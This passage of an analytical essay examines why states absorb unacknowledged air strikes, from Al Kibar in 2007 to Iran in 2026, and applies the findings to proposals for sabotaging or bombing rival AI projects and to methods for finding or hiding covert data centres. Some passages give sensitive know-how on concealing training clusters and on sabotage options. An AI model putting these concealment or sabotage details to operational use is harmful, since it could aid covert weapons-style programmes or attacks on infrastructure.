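Shulsky adds a motive that he thinks Carson neglects. A government that complains loudly about an attack and then does little shows its weakness. This fits Assad's position fairly well, since he could not expect to win a war with Israel and loud protests would have made his inaction look feebler.

One of the three reviewers, John Schuessler, reports that Carson's logic accounts for both the outcome and the process in 12 of the 16 interventions he studied. But Schuessler suspects that moderate stakes explain much of this, because major powers fight in secret over things they can bear to lose. Assad could do without the reactor, and his government survived another seventeen years. A leader who thought his survival depended on what the attacker had destroyed might not care whether the attacker kept quiet.

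### Denials that nobody believes

Israel's responsibility for the 2007 strike was obvious, so its silence cannot have worked mainly by creating doubt about who did it. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich use the term "implausible deniability" for a government's refusal to acknowledge an act that everyone can trace to it. An essay in E-International Relations applies the idea to Russia, which exploits the ambiguity of attacks it does not acknowledge but other governments can identify.

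Even a thin pretence of ignorance can make a strike easier for the target to ignore. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) compares the target to a professor who forbids students to read other things in class. If a student reads on a phone, the professor can ignore it because he might not have noticed. If the student holds up a newspaper, the professor loses authority by ignoring it. Claiming a strike is like holding up the newspaper. Thomas Schelling, the theorist of bargaining and deterrence, made the same point about the game of chicken, where a player who publicly declines an invitation to play has already played and lost face. An attacker who keeps quiet has not issued that invitation, even if the target knows who sent the planes.

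Silence has an advantage over denial for the attacker. In *#SorryNotSorry*, Brown and Fazal (2021) find that governments accused of cyberattacks typically neither confirm nor deny responsibility, and argue that this can keep a crisis stable while leaving open the possibility that the accused government was responsible. Israel wanted something similar in 2007. It hoped to spare Assad, but Olmert also wanted Iran to draw a lesson from the strike, which an outright denial would have undermined.

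Governments that are attacked can also benefit from ambiguity. Troitskiy (2026) writes in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* that Russian sabotage of cables under the Baltic Sea offers its targets "an off-ramp of inconspicuous compliance", and that Western officials may publicly downplay such incidents. After the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities, Saudi Arabia and the United States both blamed Iran, which denied involvement. Pischedda and Cheon (2023) report in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* that Carson attributes the two countries' restraint partly to the lack of conclusive proof or a claim of responsibility, because a tough response would have looked illegitimate and lost them allied support.

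Pischedda and Cheon are sceptical, though, because angry people may blame an enemy with great confidence on very little evidence. When the American battleship Maine sank in Cuba in 1898, nobody claimed responsibility and it was unclear whether Spain was involved, but Americans still made the sinking a rallying cry for war with Spain.

### What people say in experiments

The effect of silence is hard to isolate in historical cases because they also differ in other ways. Several researchers have therefore described imaginary attacks to volunteers, randomly varied one detail, and asked how the volunteers' country should respond.

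Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied whether an attack was physical or cyber, how much damage it did, how certain the government was about the culprit, and when it identified the culprit. They found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. Covertness, by which they meant the certainty and timing of attribution, mattered most. Bloch and McManus point out that participants in this study had only a terse statement from their own government and no reply from the accused government.

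Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and Public Opinion*, found a similar pattern among 2,025 Americans. Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell, although the effect depended on the suspect and on the participant's political party. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a typical question, in which participants chose between retaliating against China on 70 per cent certainty and against Britain on 40 per cent.

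These two studies show that doubt about the culprit restrains people. They are of limited use for understanding Al Kibar, because Syria named Israel the next day. Experiments on attacks where the culprit is obvious are more relevant.

In May 2022, Pischedda and Cheon surveyed 854 American residents about a fictional explosion at a NATO base in Poland that supplied Ukraine. All participants read that intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but could not exclude an accident. Half read that Russia had claimed the explosion, and the rest that it had denied it. The denial made no statistically significant difference to support for an air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine or for war against Russian forces there, but it did make people less willing to give in to Russia's demands. That drawback matters little for a strike like Al Kibar, because Israel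 had already destroyed the reactor it wanted gone and was not demanding anything.

Bloch and McManus got a different result with a story about attacks on American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, in which two ships sank. In their main experiment, 954 Americans read that independent observers had identified the attackers' ships as Iranian, and that Iran had either claimed or denied the attack. Iran's denial lowered the desire for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. Support for an air strike fell by 22 per cent and support for war by 19 per cent.

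They also estimated that doubt about Iran's guilt accounted for 32 per cent of the effect, less worry about America's reputation for 22 per cent, and a weaker sense of insult for 10 per cent. When they named Qatar as the attacker to 477 other participants, the effect was about 50 per cent larger, and doubt accounted for 60 per cent of it. Participants evidently found a denial easier to believe when it came from a friendlier country.

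A third version, with 492 participants, best matches an open secret. It named Iran again but added satellite images, eyewitnesses, foreign intelligence and press investigations that all implicated Iran's leaders. The effect shrank to roughly three points, less than a quarter of its size in the main experiment, and fell short of the standard that Bloch and McManus had set in advance. Even with this evidence, some participants doubted Iran's guilt.

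If these results carry over to real crises, refusing to acknowledge an obvious attack probably helps a little to prevent escalation. Bloch and McManus tested only flat denials, and they expect silence to help less because people may take it as an admission. They also expect a smaller effect when the target is militarily weak, because its people will be reluctant to fight whether or not the attacker admits responsibility. Syria was weak, and its public had little influence over Assad's decisions. But Bloch and McManus think worries about reputation and insult affect governing elites at least as much as the public.

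These experiments varied what people knew about who had attacked, not what had been hit. Assad most wanted to hide what had been hit. He admitted within a month that Israel had bombed a building, but lied about what the building was. An experiment on the zone of denial would have to tell all participants that the enemy had struck, then tell half that it had hit an empty warehouse and the other half that it had hit the country's most important weapons project.

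### Soldiers' answers

In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) gave a scenario to 735 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, rather than to ordinary Americans, who do not decide how to answer a strike. In the scenario, an attack near the Somali coast had killed or injured four American soldiers and eight civilians. Depending on the version, the attackers were Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor, and they used either armed force or a cyberattack. Sukin and Hedgecock treated proxies and cyberattacks as more deniable.

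The cadets escalated more often after the deniable attacks, but less violently. After cyberattacks, 40.7 per cent chose a response that counted as escalation, compared with 5 per cent after armed attacks. When Iran's own army was responsible, 27 per cent wanted an armed attack on Iran, compared with 7 per cent when Iranian-backed insurgents were responsible, even though most cadets given that scenario thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong.

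The finding about frequency is weaker than it looks. Escalation here meant moving from cyber to armed force, or from a proxy to its sponsor, so cadets who read about an armed attack by Iran's army could not escalate. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the problem and compare the answers with random choice. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-backed group, 54 per cent escalated, against 43 per cent by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 per cent did, against 29 per cent by chance. The available options therefore don't fully explain the difference.

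They mention Al Kibar as a case where certainty and deniability coexisted, but that strike used eight fighter-bombers, not a proxy or a computer virus. Iran's response to the Damascus attack also fits their pattern badly, since Iran answered an unacknowledged strike with one of the largest barrages of its kind. The cadets' reasoning is perhaps more useful than the percentages. Many wanted to deter another attack without starting a bigger conflict, and several explained that doing nothing would invite more attacks. A struck government may feel the same pressure to respond even if its public never hears of the strike.

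### When exposure makes matters worse

Most of these theories imply that publicity is dangerous because it embarrasses the target. Jacob Otto and William Spaniel make a different argument in *Doubling Down* (2021), a mathematical model of governments caught doing something objectionable in secret. Exposure may shame a half-hearted government into stopping the activity, but a determined one may do more of it because it no longer has a secret to protect. A rival cannot be sure beforehand which kind of government it is facing, so it may regret exposing the activity. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* also says that the political effect of exposure depends on how resolved the attacking state is.

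Syria kept its reactor secret and Israel kept its strike secret, so Otto and Spaniel's argument that exposure can lead a government to escalate a secret action applies to both. If Washington had published its photographs in the summer of 2007, Assad might have hurried to start the reactor. By the American briefing in April 2008, the reactor was gone and Israel had no need to bomb the site again. Exposure was therefore much safer after the strike than before it, and the calm that followed the briefing does not refute their argument.

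### A worked example

The various motives fit into a simple calculation. Suppose a leader has just lost a hidden weapons plant to an air strike. If he does nothing, he suffers an audience cost, *A*, but only if the public finds out, which has a probability *p*. Doing nothing therefore costs him *p* × *A* on average. If he retaliates, he bears the expected cost of fighting, *C*, and also the cost of exposing the programme, *E*, because a war would make everyone ask what the enemy had hit. He absorbs the strike if

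*p* × *A* < *C* + *E*

With invented values of *A* = 10, *C* = 4 and *E* = 3, he loses 7 by retaliating and 10*p* by doing nothing, so he absorbs the strike as long as *p* is below 0.7. If an announcement by the attacker would make *p* 0.9, he would lose 9 by doing nothing, so he would fight. If the attacker's silence lowers *p* to 0.5, he loses only 5 by doing nothing and stays quiet.

Silence affects whether a leader retaliates only when his loss from fighting would fall in the middle of the range. A leader who would lose 12 by fighting will hold back even if the whole world knows about the strike, which is roughly Saddam's position in 1981. A leader who would lose only 1 and has nothing to hide will retaliate unless *p* is below 0.1, and no attacker can guarantee that after bombing a building in a capital city.

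The formula can be checked against the American briefing of April 2008, which pushed *p* close to 1 and, by revealing the reactor, removed most of *E*. With the numbers above, doing nothing would then have meant a loss of 10 and fighting a loss of only 4, so the formula predicts retaliation, but Assad did not retaliate. Either he had always expected fighting to be worse than that, or the audience cost had shrunk in the seven months since the strike. If the audience cost had fallen to 3, he would still have stayed quiet. Because either change would make the formula fit, it can help keep the motives distinct but cannot prove which of them mattered.

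The model also omits several factors. The target can itself raise *p*, as Iran did in April 2024 when its state media announced the deaths in Damascus. An attacker's open claim may increase *A* as well as *p*, since it publicly challenges the target to respond. Different audiences also know different things, as the anger of Syria's security chiefs over General Suleiman's death showed. Finally, retaliation can have the benefit of discouraging the next attack. If that benefit is worth 2, the net cost of fighting back in the example drops from 7 to 5, and the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5.

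A leader may also have a third option, a small, well-advertised reply that would satisfy his audience. Suppose everyone knows of the strike, and he rates the harm from doing nothing at 10, from war at 12 and from the small reply at 3. He will choose the small reply, much as Iran did when it fired at Al Udeid in June 2025.

### The cases side by side

| Attack | Claimed at once? | Secret the target wanted to protect | Loss the public could see | Other reasons to avoid war | Reply by force |
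|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Yes, the next day | None at the reactor | A well-known reactor | War with Iran | None |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | No | An undeclared reactor | Almost none | Military weakness, possible peace talks | None |
| Suleiman, 2008 | No | His work and a security failure | A little-known general | Peace talks | None |
| Air strikes in Syria, 2013–2018 | Rarely | Arms shipments to Hezbollah | Varied | Civil war | Syrian air-defence fire |
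| Damascus, April 2024 | No | None that outweighed revenge | A diplomatic building and senior officers | Wish to limit escalation | More than 300 drones and missiles |
| Near Isfahan, April 2024 | No | Probably the loss of an air-defence battery | Very little | Recent barrage, threat of a larger attack | None |
| Haniyeh, July 2024 | No | None | A famous guest | Hope of a ceasefire in Gaza | Delayed two months, with other causes |
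| Iranian military sites, October 2024 | Yes | Possibly nuclear work | Air defences and missile plants | Weakened defences | None before June 2025 |
| Israel's campaign in Iran, June 2025 | Yes | None | Commanders, scientists and nuclear sites | Few, since the bombing continued | Waves of drones and missiles |
| American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Yes | None | Three nuclear sites | Fear of a longer American campaign | One salvo, with a warning |
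| War on Iran, February 2026 | Yes | None | The supreme leader | Few, since the government itself was a target | Large and prolonged |

Four of the six unclaimed attacks drew no attack in return, compared with two of the five claimed ones. But the claimed group includes the campaign of June 2025 and the war of 2026, which Israel and the United States could not have kept quiet about, so neither shows what silence would have achieved. Without those two, two of the three claimed attacks drew no attack in return, the same proportion as for the unclaimed ones.

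The choice of what to count as a case can also skew the result. The table lists Israel's air campaign in Syria as a single case. Counting each of its hundreds of strikes separately would make silence appear to prevent escalation almost every time, but Assad was fighting to survive a civil war throughout, which may also explain his restraint.

### Conditions that favour absorption

The cases and the theories together suggest six things that make a target more likely to absorb a strike.

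1. The target has a guilty secret. Assad had a safeguards breach to hide, while Iran had no comparable reason to conceal the attack on its consular building.
2. Few people witness the attack or know what it hit. Insiders such as Suleiman's colleagues count as witnesses too.
3. The public sees few deaths. Concealment matters here as well as the number of dead, since Syria hid the deaths at Al Kibar.
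4. Other governments cooperate. Washington kept quiet about Al Kibar, and Turkey let the matter drop. Jessica Weeks, another reviewer in Goddard's forum, notes that in Carson's theory a government is more likely to keep a rival's secret when others are keeping it too. One talkative government could therefore end the arrangement, although the American leaks about Isfahan did not.
5. One strike is enough. A target that expects more attacks has a stronger reason to hit back, both to deter them and because it has less left to lose. Syria absorbed repeated strikes during its civil war, so this condition helps but is not essential.
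6. The target has other reasons to avoid a war, such as a stronger enemy, another conflict or negotiations it wants to save.

The sixth condition has the best support. It held in every case where the target did not retaliate, whether or not Israel claimed the attack. It is not sufficient for restraint, since Iran also said in April 2024 that it wanted to limit escalation but fired anyway. Iraq did not retaliate for Osirak even though, unlike Syria at Al Kibar, it had no guilty secret to protect. No case in the table shows a government that was ready to fight and held back only because the attacker said nothing.

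The second condition is becoming harder to meet. Winter-Levy lists commercial satellite images, smartphones, social media and amateur investigators among the things that now expose covert operations. Carson expects governments to adapt by relying more on open secrets.

### How the choice of cases distorts the picture

Eleven entries are very few for six conditions, and they are not independent. Israel carried out or joined ten of the eleven attacks, and only three countries were struck. Several entries belong to the conflict between Israel and Iran, in which each attack changed the meaning of the next. All the attackers had far better air forces than their targets, so the table has no example of a government struck by an equal.

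Leaders are most likely to stay silent about an attack when they expect silence to work, which makes silence look more effective than it is. This is partly why Bloch and McManus ran experiments. Israel had psychologists' reports on Assad before it decided to stay silent. If the psychologists had concluded that he would fight even if Israel said nothing, Israel might have chosen a larger strike or none at all.

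A state that keeps quiet about a strike also tends to take other precautions. Israel chose the smaller of two air-attack plans in 2007 for the same reason it kept quiet, so nobody can tell how much of Syria's restraint was due to the small bomb load and how much to Israel's silence. Weeks raises a similar objection to Carson's evidence, arguing that leaders choose how much risk to run before they choose how much to hide.

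Another bias works in the opposite direction. Dan Reiter, who also wrote the study of Osirak, warns in the same forum that governments that wanted secrecy often conceal or destroy the records afterwards. The surviving evidence may be thinnest for small operations and for those of authoritarian states. If both sides hid a strike and the target did not retaliate, that case would be the best evidence that silence prevents escalation, but it would be missing from the table.

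## Proposals to disable AI projects by force, and the part secrecy plays in them

Much of the debate about attacking AI projects goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, might overpower every rival, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect other powers to find both prospects intolerable and to sabotage any project that seems to be getting close to superintelligence. If every government knows this, they argue, none will dare to try for a monopoly. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

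Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to attack first to stop an AI project it fears, whereas under nuclear deterrence it threatens to strike back after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

The possible measures escalate in steps. States would begin by spying on each other's projects. They could then interfere covertly, for instance by degrading a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Open cyberattacks are a more severe step, and physical attacks on data centres are the most severe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the three men present physical attacks as a last resort.

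Secrecy belongs mainly to the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to discuss openly which projects they would not tolerate and to let each other verify their work. They also want data centres in the countryside, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. Israel did nothing comparable before it bombed Al Kibar, because it wanted to destroy one reactor and a warning would have removed the element of surprise. MAIM is meant to make attacks unnecessary, which works only if rivals expect them.

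### Known threats and hidden attackers

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in favour of MAIM, argues that the United States must make clear its position on rivals' destabilising projects. A government could state its position publicly and still decline to acknowledge any particular act of sabotage. Critics and defenders of MAIM disagree about whether this combination would deter anyone.

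In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including certainty about who had attacked, and conclude that MAIM lacks or may lack all of them. They write that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style, so a victim might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that identifying the attacker matters only if deterrence depends on retaliation. They argue that MAIM doesn't, because a government that expects its project to be wrecked has a reason to hold back, whoever the attacker would be.

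Their reply works for deterrence in general, but it fits badly with another part of their argument. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if governments have failed to agree on what is unacceptable, early attacks can themselves show that a project has crossed a line. Sabotage that engineers mistook for a technical fault would slow a project without its sponsor learning that it had crossed one. For sabotage to show this, the target's government has to recognise it as an attack, and probably has to know whose line it crossed. The sabotage therefore cannot be secret from that government, though it can go unacknowledged, as the strike on Al Kibar did.

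A threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American position as proof that vague threats work, since no rival has tested how much damage would trigger a response. But if the American threat works, it deters the kind of sabotage MAIM depends on.

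Covert sabotage matters to the scheme because it gives governments an option short of bombing. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better security could make such sabotage infeasible. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, an arrangement the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, used three personal judgements to estimate the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more, taking the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that China would attack and delay American work by at least six months, and if that happened, 60 per cent likely that Washington would back down. He multiplies the three to get about 25 per cent.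 But the second estimate already includes the delay, so his figures imply a 42 per cent chance of the delay and a 25 per cent chance of a delay followed by an American retreat.

Delaney also ranks China's options by severity, with cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage at the mild end. He thinks the options become much less likely as they get more severe. If he is right, the most likely attacks are also the ones an attacker could most easily avoid acknowledging.

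### A draft treaty that requires a public statement

In 2023, two years before MAIM, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for open force. He wrote in TIME that the members of a moratorium on advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (cited in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*). MIRI researchers later turned the idea into treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

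The draft forbids training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military attacks on AI hardware. A member may take them against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the state is building superintelligence or is about to start. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The member may not use the attack as a pretext for regime change or taking territory.

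The attacker must also publish a statement "at initiation or as soon as security permits". It must explain the attack's purpose, identify the activities and assets attacked, and say what would end the action. The coalition's Executive Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues say they spelled out these rules because clear incentives strengthen deterrence and written conditions make abuse harder. An attacker that stayed silent, as Israel did in 2007, would break the agreement, although "as soon as security permits" might excuse a delay of days or weeks.

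The draft replaces silence with a promise by members not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or to take reprisals. That promise would be weakest where it mattered most, because a state outside the agreement has promised nothing and a member hiding a project has already broken its word. The legal basis is also shaky. The draft invokes self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and extends it to pre-emptive action against a technology, which goes well beyond what most lawyers accept. One could at least argue that members had consented in advance.

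Before anyone used force, the coalition could send inspectors. A state would have to admit them within 24 hours, far faster than the IAEA ever got access in Syria, and up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As written, this seems to let either country block an inspection on its own territory.

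Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for Article XII: sanctions on Iran, the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. They do not list Al Kibar. It would fit in one way, as a single narrow attack on a hidden project, but Israel kept silent about it and Article XII requires public statements. Stuxnet has the same problem, since they can say only that the United States and Israel "reportedly" collaborated on it.

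### Deciding when a project has gone too far

An attacker needs to know that a rival is close to superintelligence, and critics of MAIM doubt that anyone could know this. In 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argued that AI development has no obvious threshold for an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity and easily misreads it. Wildeford and Delaney add that a leading state could advance in steps too small for any one to justify a war.

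Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human involvement. David Abecassis, a researcher behind the MIRI draft, objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months to years. They also defend some vagueness, and an example from Delaney supports them. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if it could intrude freely.

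A red line is of little use if rivals cannot tell who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible errors. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Or they might count chips and data centres correctly but miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials because it needed much less hardware than they expected for such a capable model. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each government attacks early because it expects the other to.

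Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government can misread its rival under any doctrine. But a doctrine that makes sabotage normal also makes it easier to act on a misreading. Silence adds to this risk because an attacker that admits nothing never has to show its evidence. Israel was right about Al Kibar, but other governments had to wait for the American briefing to see the evidence.

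Mazarr would rather have Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would offer total dominance. He also advises the United States to protect its AI industry by "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of it, and to improve its intelligence on China's. If both countries took that advice, they would have less to fear from a first strike, but each would be more suspicious of what the other had hidden.

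### What a hidden project would need

A clandestine AI project needs the same things as an open one: thousands of specialised chips networked together, a large supply of electricity, cooling equipment, and researchers and technicians to run the system. It produces a set of model weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. These are stored in computer files, so a copy may survive elsewhere after an attack destroys the chips.

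The electricity is hard to do without. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the consumption of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and the power column below is scaled down from that figure. The training times and the ratings of satellite images come from Scher and colleagues.

| H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Satellite and aerial images |
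|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | Under 3 hours | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | About 28 hours | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 12 days | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 0.13 megawatts | 117 days | Not useful |

A patient government could therefore break the draft treaty's limit with a site too small to stand out from the air. But Scher and colleagues deliberately set that limit below the level of the leading models of 2025. A project to overtake the best laboratories would need far more computing. Hendrycks and Khoja say such work takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too big and too hot to put underground easily.

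This may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the yearly improvement in chips' performance per watt at 1.6 times. If both trends held for three years, training the same model would take less than a hundredth of the electricity. The draft treaty bans research into better algorithms and chips partly for this reason.

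### How others might find it

Satellites are the obvious first way to look for hidden data centres. Scher and colleagues write that sites with more than 10,000 H100s usually have a large footprint, their own electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature. Syria could leave power lines off Al Kibar because the reactor was not there to supply electricity, but a data centre needs a power supply. Its builders could bury the cables, but the digging would take a long time and satellites could see it. They could also put the chips in an old aluminium smelter, which already uses a great deal of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit all such smelters. A site with its own generator would be harder to find. Some naval reactors produce more than 100 megawatts, so a government with that technology might run a large site off the grid.

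Sales records are another way to find hidden chips, because few companies make advanced ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the rest too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. This is a loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since a million H100s in one place would draw about 1.3 gigawatts. Smuggling makes the records less reliable. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also checking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre parts.

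People may be the best source of information about small sites, which satellites miss. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of any size, and their draft offers informants asylum. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. One laboratory head said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a leading model. If several of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, foreign intelligence services might notice. The Al Kibar case supports this focus on people, because one official's photographs settled what satellite images could not.

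*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could rule one out with full confidence. Seeing inside a data centre would also reveal less about its purpose than seeing inside Al Kibar did, because the reactor's design pointed to plutonium production, while the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to tell these uses apart.

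### The rules in December 2026

No international agreement forbids governments from developing advanced AI in secret, and no international body can inspect suspected sites as the IAEA inspects nuclear ones. The existing commitments that Scher and colleagues mention are much narrower. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, and the European Union's AI Act protects people who report breaches of it. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was no political will for the treaty they proposed.

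A government that suspects a rival of hiding an AI project must rely on its own intelligence and whatever its allies share. Some of the methods in *How to Catch a GPU* require access to the rival's airspace or help from its electricity companies, and a hostile government has no duty to provide either.

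## Whether a strike on a hidden AI project could be absorbed in silence

Early on 6 April 2026 an air strike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The university's president said staff there had spent two years training AI models in Persian, according to Middle East Eye. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) reported that neither the United States nor Israel took credit. Iran still publicised the attack the same day, and state media named the building. In an open letter, Sharif University of Technology (2026) blamed both countries, described the loss of servers and decades of research data, and asked other universities to condemn the attack publicly.

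This is the closest real case to an unacknowledged strike on an AI project, and Iran behaved very differently from Syria in 2007. But the centre was not secret, and Iran had already been at war for five weeks, so losing one more building could hardly have determined whether it fought back. Iran agreed to a truce the next day. No publicly known strike has hit a secret AI project, so any forecast about one has to be inferred from cases that resemble it in part. The six conditions that favour absorption help identify where those cases differ from it.

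### A guilty secret

Assad was hiding a breach of Syria's safeguards agreement, but a government that secretly builds advanced AI today breaks no comparable agreement. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments see AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. A government whose AI project was struck could therefore present itself as the injured party.

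An AI project is also easier to pass off as civilian than a reactor, because banks and universities can use the same chips. A plausible civilian explanation can encourage a government to protest a strike as well as to stay quiet about it. A student who had worked at the Sharif centre told Middle East Eye that it had no military connection. Whether or not that was the whole truth, Iran could show the world the damage without revealing much.

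A government might have something to hide even if no agreement forbids its project. It might have used smuggled chips or a stolen model, or kept the work from its allies. It might also want to conceal how badly its security services had failed, as Syria perhaps did after General Suleiman's death. Delaney suggests that if foreign sabotage made Washington slow its AI work, it could save face by attributing the slowdown to its own worries about safety. By extension, a government that had lost its main training site could announce a safety pause and never mention an attack. That would give it a zone of denial like Assad's, provided few people had seen the site burning.

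Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, and that governments will accept sabotage more readily once they understand the danger. If so, a secret project might become shameful without any treaty. A signed agreement would do this more reliably because it would define the breach in advance. Even then, Syria's example suggests that a breach gives a leader more reason to lie about what was hit than to leave the attack unanswered.

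### How quickly people would notice

The war of 2026 produced the first good evidence of how attacks on data centres become public. On 1 March, at about 4.30 pm, what Amazon called "objects" struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon told customers about a power problem 49 minutes later, according to the times in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026), and disclosed the strike and the fire about five hours after the impact. Late the next day, it said that two of its centres in the Emirates had been "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026).

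*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attacks interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Amazon had to explain the failures to its customers. A hidden state project has no paying customers, so its loss would not become public in this way.

A later attack on Bahrain shows what happens without that alarm. On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure there with cruise missiles. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States. Amazon's status page showed no new damage, because earlier attacks had already taken its Bahrain region offline. But the following week, Bloomberg News found damage at two sites in publicly downloadable images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. An analyst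 quoted in OODA Loop's *Amazon data centers hit in Iran strikes, satellite images show* said the images fitted the timing and locations Iran had given but did not show how bad the damage was.

Iran had told everyone where to look, but if an attacker kept quiet, analysts would have to find one burnt building among many. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, chemical plants and large hospitals also draw power around the clock. A fire at a site with 10,000 H100 chips, which would use about 13 megawatts, might therefore look like an ordinary industrial accident. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

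Bigger sites are harder to disguise. Epoch AI, a research group that maps large data centres, says in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that they can be identified by their massive cooling equipment. But in a passage quoted by 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group warns that its count may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, a threshold equivalent to about 77,000 H100s. A project well below that size has a fair chance of being absent from public maps when it is struck.

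Governments can also restrict satellite images. In April 2026 the American company Planet Labs said it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone, after the American government asked all satellite imagery providers to do so (Shakil, 2026). Such requests could help an attacker with influence over the companies, but they may not bind foreign operators, and rival governments have their own satellites.

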